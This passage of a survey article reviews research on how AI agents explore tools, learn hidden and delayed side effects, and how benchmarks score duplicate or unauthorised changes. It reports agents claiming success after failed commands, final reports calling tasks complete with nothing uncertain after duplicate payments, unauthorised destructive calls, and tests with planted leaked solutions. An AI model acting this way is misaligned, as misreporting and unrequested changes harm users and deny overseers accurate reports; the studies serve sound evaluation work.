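The AppWorld gain must be mostly due to chance, since the agent hardly ever called the command. GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, did better on Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution in about 63% of the runs where it saw one. On AppWorld, it saw the command in every run but used it in only 0.3% of them.

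The agents don't seem to have ignored the solutions because they suspected a trap or thought that using the file would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning after each solution they saw and didn't use, and it found no case of suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in half of these runs, mentioned it only in passing in another 45%, and said that it preferred its own approach in 5%. The test may be harder to interpret with models trained not to exploit leaked answers, which could have a good reason to leave the file alone.

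Several things changed how often agents used what they saw:

- **Reasoning.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting.
- **Prompts.** With a basic prompt, the agent used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. The 37% in the table came with an instruction to investigate every file it discovered. When the researchers interrupted the agent just after it saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, the rate rose to 53%.
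- **Tools.** Adding a file editor to the plain command line lowered the rate in all four combinations of model and agent program that the researchers tried on SWE-bench. In one of them it fell from 17.4% to 11.3%, while task success rose from 46.9% to 50.9%.
- **Training.** A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved more of them in one attempt than a model trained on a broader mix (44.2% against 34.5%), but it used the planted command less often (3.7% against 6.3%).

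Engländer and colleagues conclude that the most curious configurations also perform best on the ordinary benchmarks. This holds for their prompts, but the file editor made agents more successful and less observant. They also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents notice unexpected things, including one in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task, but none made agents notice such things more often.

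A planted solution is much easier to act on than a side effect, because it helps with the agent's current task. An agent that overlooks a command offering the complete answer could just as easily overlook a line in a listing that shows a broken link. Agents found and ran the file in 95% of runs when they were told to, so their problem was noticing that it mattered without being told.

### How much agents discover when they explore freely

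In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the other failure, investigating too little. They put agents in text-based simulations of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents had no task except to learn as much as they could in up to 100 steps. The researchers had a list of checkpoints for each simulation, such as places to reach, objects to find and things an object can do. An agent's *coverage* is the share of these that it reached or observed.

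Afterwards, the agent wrote a summary of what it had learned, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, used the summary to attempt tasks in the same environment. The last column shows how much the summary changed that model's success rate. All figures are averages over the three environments.

| Explorer | Steps taken | Coverage | Change in later success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
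| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Most of the models stopped exploring long before they ran out of steps. Reinforcement learning on tasks made both Qwen models explore less, presumably because it rewards them only for finishing the tasks. Poor exploration was worse than none, since the summaries from all the small models lowered later success. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, found nearly everything. It may also have written better summaries, so its coverage might not account for the whole 8.6-point gain.

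Ye and colleagues then trained the small models to explore, using coverage as the reward. They mixed one round of exploration with every five rounds of ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9% after training on tasks alone and 77.2% after the mixed training. Letting the model explore before each task raised its success rate to 79.5% after the mixed training but slightly lowered it after training on tasks alone. With the mixed training, the agent also repeated actions less when it failed (25% of the time, down from 63%) and recovered from 20% of its errors, up from none.

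Coverage has the same weakness as the vocabulary people gave the Kinova robot. Someone has to write the checkpoints, so an agent gets no reward for discovering an effect that isn't among them. The reward also doesn't account for damage, which matters little in a simulated kitchen but would matter on a company's shared drive.

### Training that discourages trial calls

Developers have a reason to discourage exploration, because every trial call takes time and costs money. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that discouraging it can cause problems. The researchers trained small models on some AppWorld applications and tested them on tasks that needed applications the models had never seen. One of the existing methods they tested, MatchTIR, rewards a model for making the same calls as a reference solution, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final result.

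The ToolCompass method adds a second training goal to the ordinary one. It sorts the training tools by function, so that searching for products in a shop and searching for songs in a music app both count as "search". Training then makes the model's internal representations of tool calls more similar when the calls share a function and less similar when they don't. This is meant to make a model facing a new application first try the tools that resemble ones it knows.

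The success rates below are for a model with 4 billion parameters. The last two columns are averages for tasks with unseen applications.

| Training | Success, familiar applications | Success, unseen applications | Calls | Useful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 56.8% | 31.6 | 10.5 |
| MatchTIR | 69.1% | 54.0% | 20.9 | 4.2 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% | 26.5 | 12.6 |

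MatchTIR cut calls by a third. That helped with familiar applications, where the model already knew what to do, but success with unseen applications fell by about three points. A 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. ToolCompass reduced wasted trials from 12.8 to 4.1 while keeping the useful ones.

The total number of calls is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent investigates enough. ToolCompass's approach could also mislead an agent about side effects, because tools with the same function, such as one that archives emails and one that archives folders, can differ in what else they change.

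### Learning rules that no model knew beforehand

A model may score well in a familiar setting because of what it already knew. To measure learning separately, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with invented rules, some of them the opposite of what a player would expect. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times, and their *learning gain* is the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few.

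Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when its prompt contained the full record of earlier rounds, but only 0.3 points in a control where it started each round afresh, which shows that the gain comes from experience. Every row of the table uses the same agent program except the first, where Claude Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
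| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Current models do learn unfamiliar rules by experimenting. The human lead in the best score overstates the human advantage, because it compares the best of 21 to 30 students in each game with model scores averaged over repeated runs. The top five students together scored below Claude Opus 5.5.

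The game logs contain both failures. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Claude Opus 5 decided after several failed attempts that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept making the ones it knew. In a game about an inn with haunted rooms, it stated the relevant taboos correctly but didn't think through what each choice would rule out. It gave away the safe rooms too early, which left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. In the next round it kept safe rooms free for the guests who needed them.

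An agent can also overgeneralise from one observation. After one combination failed in the gem game, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt added an instruction to avoid many others, one of which would have worked. Li and colleagues suggest keeping full records so that an agent can return to the evidence. Full records beat every method that summarised experience with Kimi K3 but not with Claude Opus 5, so whether the advice holds may depend on the model.

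In half of the games, the characters or layout change from round to round while the underlying rule stays the same. These changes slowed learning a lot for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when the same game repeated and by 2.2 when the details changed. In an office game, Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch, while Claude Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses. An agent that remembers only that archiving "Old contracts" went well has a similar problem, because it also needs to know that the folder had no links.

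### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that leading models still explore poorly. The benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation announced on 25 March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. On a leaderboard from that spring, reposted on Elektrine, none of four leading models scored above 0.3%.

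*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapted one. With the adapted set-up and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, ARC Prize listed the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%, a score that required the adapted set-up.

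In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier steps, and the program condenses older material when the record gets long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same two changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Some of what looks like poor investigation is therefore forgetting, which developers can reduce without changing the model.

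GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the rules of each game in its own compact code. In a separate test where it could also write programs, it built a simulator for a maze with moving guards and checked the simulator's predictions against the game. An agent would need to do something similar to learn a tool's action model. Engländer and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so the best current models may overlook solutions much less often than those did.

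Learning a game is still easier than learning the side effects of a tool in use. A player who ruins a level can restart it, and nobody is harmed. The screen shows the board after every move, whereas the response from `archive` doesn't show a broken link. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, and no colleague is changing the board at the same time.

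The incentives also differ, because a player has to learn a game's rules to win, while an agent can complete its tasks without knowing a tool's side effects. ARC-AGI-3 shows that leading models can work out unfamiliar rules efficiently when their goal depends on it, but it doesn't test whether they look for effects that make no difference to the goal. Tests in which agents form and check guesses about a tool's hidden rules come closer to measuring this.

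### Whether predicting a result helps an agent act

An agent that investigates well may learn to predict what each action will do. Researchers call a system that makes such predictions a *world model*. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether better predictions lead to better actions, and in several conditions they did not.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave agents perfect predictions of what their actions would do. At each step of a desktop task, a model proposed three actions and a second copy of the model, the judge, picked one. Before the judge chose, the researchers carried out each action on the virtual machine, saved the resulting screenshots and reset the machine, so the judge could compare the real outcomes. In other versions, the judge saw only the current screen, or a language model's written prediction of what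 would happen.

They ran the test with and without a tutorial for each task. These are success rates on 360 tasks for Qwen3-VL-32B, with up to 50 steps per task:

| What the judge sees | Without tutorials | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Guessed results, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real results, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real results, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

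A tutorial raised success by ten points. Letting the agent see real results two steps ahead added about three points without a tutorial and almost nothing with one. Guessed results made the agent with a tutorial perform worse. On unfamiliar scientific software, real results gave small gains in some settings, but these were not statistically significant.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen the real results of the possible actions. Most commonly, the agent misjudged whether the task was complete, so it often stopped too early. The next most common problem was that the judge couldn't tell which result was progress, and sometimes repeated an action that had already failed. All the agents used Qwen models without special training as judges, and a stronger judge might benefit more from the same screenshots.

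The other study concerns training agents to predict the next observation. Some developers who do this credit any improvement to a better understanding of the environment. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that explanation by training some models on the wrong answers. They rewarded some copies of Qwen2.5-7B for predicting what really happened next, others for predicting an observation from an unrelated moment, and others at random. The table shows results in ALFWorld, the household simulation that Ye and colleagues also used, when the agent had a list of possible actions.

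| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| For true observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| For wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The model trained on wrong observations predicted correctly half as often as the one trained on true observations, but its success rate was less than three percentage points lower. When the agent had no list of actions to choose from, the model trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the one trained on wrong observations and 14.3% for the one trained on random rewards. All the trained models got stuck in loops much less often than the untrained one and compared alternative actions more often. Che and colleagues attribute much of the improvement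 to these habits, which don't depend on knowing how the environment works.

This also raises a doubt about the gains from exploration training. Ye and colleagues' agents repeated themselves less after training too, and comparing them with agents trained on random rewards would show how much of their improvement came from what they had learned to discover. Che and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, which had low success rates to begin with, so larger models might make better use of accurate predictions.

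Both studies measured task success, so predictions might still help an agent avoid side effects in ways these scores don't capture. But a perfect screenshot of the moment after `archive` runs would show the folder in storage and not that colleagues had lost access to it.

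## Tests with hidden, delayed and conditional effects

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on changes that a tool's response doesn't show. The test runs on a free practice version of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. This version has more than 4,000 business rules, which change records immediately when a condition is met, and 55 workflows, which can take several steps and trigger each other. Agents act through 108 tools and can't see the rules or workflows.

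### One assignment and its hidden consequences

Two of the workflows concern equipment, which ServiceNow calls assets, and the clearance level of the person who holds it:

1. Whenever a person's assets change, the first workflow counts them. If there are more than three, it lowers the person's clearance by one level.
2. Whenever a person's clearance changes, the second workflow takes away every asset that requires a higher clearance than the person now has.

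Suppose a user has three assets and clearance level 3. An agent has to assign her two more, D and E, which both require level 3. Company policy forbids giving anyone an asset above their clearance. The agent checks the levels, sees that they match and assigns D. The user now has four assets, so the first workflow lowers her clearance to 2. The second workflow then removes D, along with any other asset she holds that requires level 3. The agent sees only "success". It then assigns E, which now breaks the policy, and sees "success" again.

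A quick probe would probably miss this effect. If the agent assigned one asset to a new test user, nothing else would happen. The agent would have to assign four assets and then think to check the user's clearance.

Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks that took 13 actions on average. They counted how often an agent reached the goal, and how often it did so without breaking any stated constraint. In one condition the agent saw only the tools' responses. In the other it also saw a log of every relevant change, listing the table, field, old value and new value.

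| Model | Goal met, responses only | Goal met with no constraint broken, responses only | Goal met, with logs | Goal met with no constraint broken, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With 50 tasks, 2% is a single task. Missing information explains only part of the failure. The logs helped every model, but even with them Sonnet 4.5 broke a constraint in almost half of the tasks where it reached the goal.

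The logs show what changed but not which rule changed it, and they are long. In one example, a single call produced 88 recorded changes in four tables. Agents lost track of the latest values, and sometimes considered a task complete after a workflow had undone their work. Some tasks were impossible without breaking a constraint. No model recognised any of these, although the prompt included an instruction to report them.

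In a separate test, models read the record of a finished run and had to name the broken constraint and the action that broke it. They were right in 4–6% of cases from the responses alone and in 24–42% with logs. When a run broke only one constraint, accuracy with logs was 70–80%. So with logs, models could often trace a single hidden effect but had trouble with several at once.

Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict the log entries that a call would produce. On average, the predicted and real lists shared only about a fifth of their combined entries. This doesn't surprise me, since a model can't infer from general knowledge that a fourth laptop lowers someone's clearance in this particular system. The scoring was also strict, and some errors were in the format of a value.

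All four models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. Experts designed the tasks to trigger the workflows, so the failure rates don't show how often such effects would arise in ordinary office work. The agents also could not experiment before the tasks. Gupta and colleagues recommend that agents use probes to learn how workflows behave, because detailed logs are expensive and often require special access.

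### Guessing hidden rules and testing the guesses

Nine months later, a different team from the one behind ToolMaster tried this on the same system. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, introduced WorldAbduct, which learns hidden rules in four steps:

1. An agent attempts a set of training tasks. A language model then reads the record and looks for surprises, such as a field that changed although no response mentioned it.
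2. The model writes a guess about which action caused the change, and under what condition.
3. A second agent tests the guess in a fresh copy of the system, using up to 50 actions. It can accept the guess, revise it and continue testing, or leave it unresolved.
4. Accepted rules go into a list that the agent consults in later tasks.

A program also checks each action against the company's written policies before the agent takes it, and can block the action or request more information. The check is reliable only if the agent's knowledge of the current state is accurate. For example, it would have let asset E through if the agent had still recorded the user's clearance as 3.

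One training task shows why the third step matters. An agent had to register six pieces of hardware at prices from $5,000 to $10,500, and all six calls succeeded. The scoring program then reported one error, which was that the system had stored the $10,500 item at $12,575. The program stops at the first mismatch, so it never checked the other five prices. The agent took the lack of other errors to mean that those prices were correct, and guessed that the system raises prices that are above $10,000.

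The testing agent created new items at $9,000 and $10,000, where this guess predicted no change. The system stored them at $10,850 and $12,000. Together with the first item, they fit one formula:

stored price = 1.15 × entered price + 500

The agent then tried other prices between $5,000 and $20,000 and other types of hardware. All 11 of its test items fitted the formula. It also found that if it corrected a price after creating the item, the price stayed correct. The system changed the price about a second after creating an item, and the response to the creation call didn't include the price.

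The agent learned the most from tests where it expected nothing to happen. If it had tested only items above $10,000, every result would have agreed with the wrong rule.

The table shows how often agents completed a task, or correctly refused an impossible one, without breaking a policy. "Best rival" is MemoHarness, which improves an agent's instructions, memory and other components based on past runs.

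| Model | Plain agent | With policy checks | Best rival | WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 65% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

A third learning method, WorldEvolver, records only the effects that appear in tool responses. It scored 20 to 30 points below WorldAbduct with every model, which suggests that learning the hidden effects helped. WorldAbduct's agents cost two to five times as much per task as plain agents.

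Across the four models, the testing agents ran 64 checks of about 16 actions each. They accepted 50 guesses unchanged and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. After merging duplicates, Gao and colleagues compared the remaining 54 rules by hand with the real workflows. They judged 49 fully correct and the other five partly correct, with the right mechanism but the wrong conditions. For example, under one rule a workflow flags only draft articles, but the real workflow also flags others.

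This is good evidence that the accepted rules were reliable. The audit covered only rules the agents had found, so it is weaker evidence of how much they missed. The 54 rules also come from four models studying the same system, so many probably describe the same workflows.

To measure the value of testing, Gao and colleagues added the guesses to the list without checking them. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent still completed 80% of the tasks, but the share of runs with no violation fell from 95% to 85%, and safe completion fell from 75% to 65%. Removing the learned rules reduced safe completion to 40%. Most of the gain in safe completion therefore came from having the rules, and a smaller part came from testing them.

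Each method was run once on 20 test tasks, so a single task is worth five percentage points. The drop without testing equals two tasks, and WorldAbduct's lead over MemoHarness equals one to three tasks. The test tasks were new variants of the ten task types used in training, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do in a part of the system it hadn't studied. Three of the ten types are impossible, and an agent earns full marks on them by refusing. If the test tasks are spread evenly across the types, an agent that refused everything would score 30%, about the same as the plain agents.

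The agents also had help that would often be missing in a real company. A scoring program flagged wrong results, such as the price of $12,575. During learning, the agents could use tools to inspect the stored data behind the responses. They could also run each check in a fresh copy of the system with the same hidden workflows. Without such a copy, an agent would have to create 11 fake items in the company's real equipment records.

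Learned rules can also go out of date. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) reports that models trained in advance to predict a company's system work well until someone changes its configuration. It proposes agents that rediscover the rules while they work. In the example of the user with the new laptop, an administrator might raise the limit from three assets to five. An agent using the old rule would then avoid assignments that had become harmless. If the administrator lowered the limit to two, the agent would make harmful assignments that the old rule treated as safe.

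### One command, launched in different ways

In ServiceNow, the hidden conditions were inside the system the agent was using, but they can also lie between the agent and its tool. An agent's command goes from the program that runs the agent to a command-line shell, then to the operating system, and then to the final program. Any of these can change the text. On some Windows set-ups, for example, `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test` instead of printing the word "test".

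Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens. They took 47,828 commands that coding agents had run for six developers on Windows and sent them along the same route again, but replaced the program that would normally carry out each command with one that only reported the text it received. This let them test commands that delete files without deleting anything.

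In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 12.0% of the Bash commands that contained double backslashes, certain kinds of embedded text or at least 1,000 characters were altered in transit. No other Bash commands changed, so just under 3% of all Bash commands were affected. Very long commands were cut off, which caused an error. Changes to backslashes were harder to notice, and in 80.7% of these cases the wrong action ran without any reported error.

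On Linux, whether a command arrived unchanged depended on how the agent's program passed it to the shell. All 1,779 commands that four agent programs passed as arguments arrived unchanged, as did more than 160,000 others in sessions that outside developers contributed. Some programs instead type the command into an interactive terminal, where a tab character can trigger automatic completion and disappear.

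This makes it easy for an agent to draw the wrong lesson from a trial. Of 426 commands that failed with a parsing error on Windows, 306 had been correct when the agent wrote them, but each error message wrongly identified the agent's text as the cause. An agent that believed the message might record that the tool doesn't accept quotation marks, when the fault was in how the command was launched. Even a correct lesson may not transfer, because a command tested when launched one way can do something else when launched another way.

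Agents often didn't notice that anything was wrong. In one task, 13 models each had to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success.

### Effects that arrive after the agent has checked

In Trofimov and Novikov's example of an invoice paid twice, the first payment had already gone through when the agent tried again. An agent can avoid that mistake by checking the account first. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, also tested cases where checking doesn't help because the effect hasn't happened yet.

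Li built six simulated services for posting, billing, support tickets, email, data and software releases. In each task the agent had to do several things exactly once, and one of its requests met a planned fault. A program kept a record of every effect that really occurred. These are the results for six leading models:

| What the agent saw | What had happened | Runs in which the effect occurred twice |
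|---|---|---|
| A timeout | The service had carried out the request, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| A server error | The service had carried out the request | 8% |
| A timeout | The request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| Success | The network had delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents almost always checked before trying again. In the third, they also checked, found nothing and resent the request, but then the original arrived too. GPT-6 Astra caused a duplicate in 25% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. In the fourth case, the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

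Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. When a request times out and a check returns an empty list, the request may be lost for good, or it may take effect after the agent has stopped waiting. The agent can't tell which. It has to resend a lost request to finish the job, so it also resends a late one, and the effect occurs twice.

A known limit on the delay would solve this, as it does for late effects in general. When every late request took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of the tasks right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour raised success only to 84%, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. An agent could use probes to learn how long requests usually take, but no number of fast requests would rule out a slow one.

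In 123 cases, an agent chose to wait at least a minute before trying again, and every time it still caused a duplicate. In almost all of these cases, the agent had waited for the delay given in the documentation, which is how long a finished action takes to appear in a list. That delay doesn't include the time a request can take to arrive.

Being able to check even made some agents less careful. When the service offered no way to look up past actions, they usually asked a human operator, and duplicates occurred in 13% of runs with a fault of this kind. The rate was 28% or more when they could look up past actions, because they trusted the results. An agent that probes a tool could make the same mistake by treating an empty list as proof that nothing will happen.

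The best remedy was to add support for *idempotency keys* to the tools. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with each key, so the agent can repeat a late request with the same key without duplicating the action. When Li added this support to every action that could cause a duplicate, agents used keys in 98% of runs without further instructions, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first attempt without a key.

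Agents rarely reported what had gone wrong. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the final report described the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A person reading such a report would have no reason to check whether a customer had paid twice.

### Scoring changes that nobody authorised

Li's grader looks mainly for repeated effects. Two other recent benchmarks cover a wider range of unwanted changes.

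*Task Success Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, has 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user authorised. A program replays the agent's changes on the starting state, checks whether they achieve the goal and flags any that aren't on the list. For instance, an agent may cancel a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel one. It may also answer a customer's email as requested and then add a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem.

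The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. Many of the runs with unauthorised changes were on 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two have the same subject. On these tasks, the scoring always counts the goal as met and counts any change made before asking the user as unauthorised. Without these tasks, the share falls to 4.1%.

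Models with similar success rates could differ greatly in safety:

| Model | Goal met | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item was linked to others, as with a recurring meeting or a customer email that has its own ticket. The agents' prompts contained the full starting state, so they had the information about those links. A policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in the three models tested with it, but also lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 points.

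In November, Kovalenko and Redchych published CAREFUL-Bench, which rescores recorded runs of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark that Mao and colleagues used to test probing. BFCL checks the final state, so it usually doesn't penalize extra calls. CAREFUL-Bench replays each run call by call and compares it with a reference solution. It fails any run that makes a destructive call the reference doesn't make, or that repeats a change that should happen once.

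Two people and two language models independently labelled which functions are destructive, and Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four labelled it that way. By this rule, 24 of the 49 functions that change anything were destructive. The labellers disagreed about several, including whether overwriting a file counts as deleting its contents. A record of every change in the state therefore does not settle which changes matter.

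The new score barely changed the ranking of 11 open models, but it put a different model first when two commercial models were included. On the basic tasks, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%. Models made extra destructive calls especially often when the function a task needed was missing. Granite-3.2-8B made 118 in 200 such conversations. It seems that a model without the right tool may use another one that does damage.

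Kovalenko and Redchych also tried a version with a simulated user who could answer questions. The reference solutions required a destructive call in 712 of the 800 conversations. No model completed more than six of these with the user's permission for every destructive call. When the models did ask questions, they mostly asked for missing details.

Both benchmarks are good at counting actions that an agent took without being asked. Like BFCL's own checker, they don't test whether the agent knows what side effects an authorised call will have.

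### Effects that appear hours or many steps later

Few tests seem to cover effects that arrive much later than the call that caused them. Li's late requests come closest, with delays of up to two hours on a simulated clock. In World of Workflows, an early assignment can make an action forbidden several steps later, but the clearance drops soon after the assignment, and an agent that checked would see it. The price change that WorldAbduct discovered took about a second to appear.

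Testing the 30-day erasure by `archive` on a real system would take 30 days. A simulated clock can skip ahead, as Li's does when an agent chooses to wait, but then the designer has to program every late effect in advance. Such a test can show whether agents discover effects the designer knew about, but it can't reveal unexpected ones in a real product.

Resets are another problem because they cancel any effects that are still pending. Researchers usually reset the environment between tasks so that one run doesn't affect the next, as Gao and colleagues did. Li avoids part of the problem by letting delayed requests finish before grading, much as SafeLife's designers let each level run on. This gives a fairer score, but the agent has already stopped and learns nothing from the result.

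Late effects are also hard to trace to their causes. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, points out that several decisions can share one consequence and that a later action can repair the damage. To grade an agent's explanation, the designer needs to know the true cause, and finding it may require rerunning the whole episode without the suspected action.

Long tests are also more expensive, since the agent has to keep working while it waits. To test whether agents learn about the erasure, a designer could have an agent manage the same drive for 60 simulated days. The first archived folders would disappear on day 30. The score would depend on whether the agent works out why, rescues the other folders it has archived, and stops using `archive` for documents people need to keep.

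## Sandboxes, copies and rollback: making experiments safe

If an agent fills a shared drive to test `archive`, colleagues could lose their files, so the agent needs somewhere else to try it. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives three reasons not to test agents on a company's live tools: the tools limit the number of calls, an agent might change real customer data, and many of the tools have no isolated version for testing. The substitutes range from a language model that makes up the tool's replies to a copy of a whole running machine.

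### Imitating the tool with a language model

When an agent calls a tool in ToolEmu, a system from 2023, a language model writes what the tool might have returned. ToolEmu covered 144 tasks and 311 tools, according to a comparison in *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026). It showed that researchers could find risky behaviour without building any real tools. *CM2* (2026) lists several successors, including a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that imitates more than 20,000 tools. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained its imitator on 241,949 real requests and responses.

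Most of these systems exist to train agents, and accuracy may not matter much for that. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) points out that an agent can learn to use a weather tool even if the weather is invented. But an agent trying to learn the side effects of a particular tool needs an accurate simulation of that tool.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 tool calls. Given the complete state and the tool's code, the model had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something, or 19–25% with reasoning switched on. They were often much better at predicting the reply. On the calls that changed something, GLM-5 got the reply right 82% of the time and the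 state 21%.

The models often missed side effects. When they failed on calls with three or more changes, they left out new records in 68–79% of the cases where the real tool had created one. For example, returning equipment should update four fields and add a log entry, but no model reproduced all five changes. The scoring is strict, and about a quarter of these failures involved a value that exists only once the code runs, such as the exact time. Current models are newer and may do better.

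Some models also invented rules. The real tool accepted three wildlife observations, but three models rejected them on the false ground that latitudes such as 38.75 are invalid. An agent that trusted these replies would add a false precondition to its action model.

An agent usually can't supply the code for an unfamiliar tool, so a model imitating the tool would have to work from the documentation. Its imitation of `archive` would move the folder and leave the links unchanged, unless the model happened to guess otherwise. The probe would reveal only what the model already expected. *Gecko* (2026) uses imitation for a task it suits better, letting an agent try out a plan and correct badly formed calls before using the real tools.

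### Dry runs and mock services

In a *dry run*, the tool runs its own code on the real data but reports what it would change instead of changing it. This can reveal a missing permission or a wrong file name. But the report includes only what the programmer chose to list, so a dry run of `archive` might print "would move 1 folder" without mentioning the links. A dry run also can't show how other programs would react. The ServiceNow workflow that lowers a user's clearance would never start, because the dry run doesn't actually assign the laptop.

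An agent should also check that the preview itself changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared a file before and after previewing an edit and found it unchanged in both tests. This check was very small and doesn't show that the preview listed every effect of the edit.

A *mock service* is a separate program that imitates a tool's interface and keeps its own data. Changes persist between calls, so an agent can share a folder, archive it and then check the link. But Asif, Puerto and colleagues (2026) warn in *MockMaster* that handwritten mocks contain errors and typically cover only a small fraction of a service's possible behaviours.

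ClawsBench shows how much work a good mock takes. Li, Choe and colleagues built mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They compared the mocks with 169 recorded exchanges with real accounts, including the changes each call made. They fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 peculiarities of the real services. The mocks accept 198 kinds of request, so there was less than one recording per kind on average, and a single recording can't show how a request behaves in different states, such as when storage is full.

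Other comparisons cover only replies. *MCP-Persona* (2026) recreates the starting state of a real session inside the simulated tool and compares the text that comes back. *MIRAGE* (2026) has a stricter test that requires a reply's values to match as well as its structure. A mock of `archive` that left the links working could pass both tests, because the real tool's reply doesn't mention links.

### Branching a database

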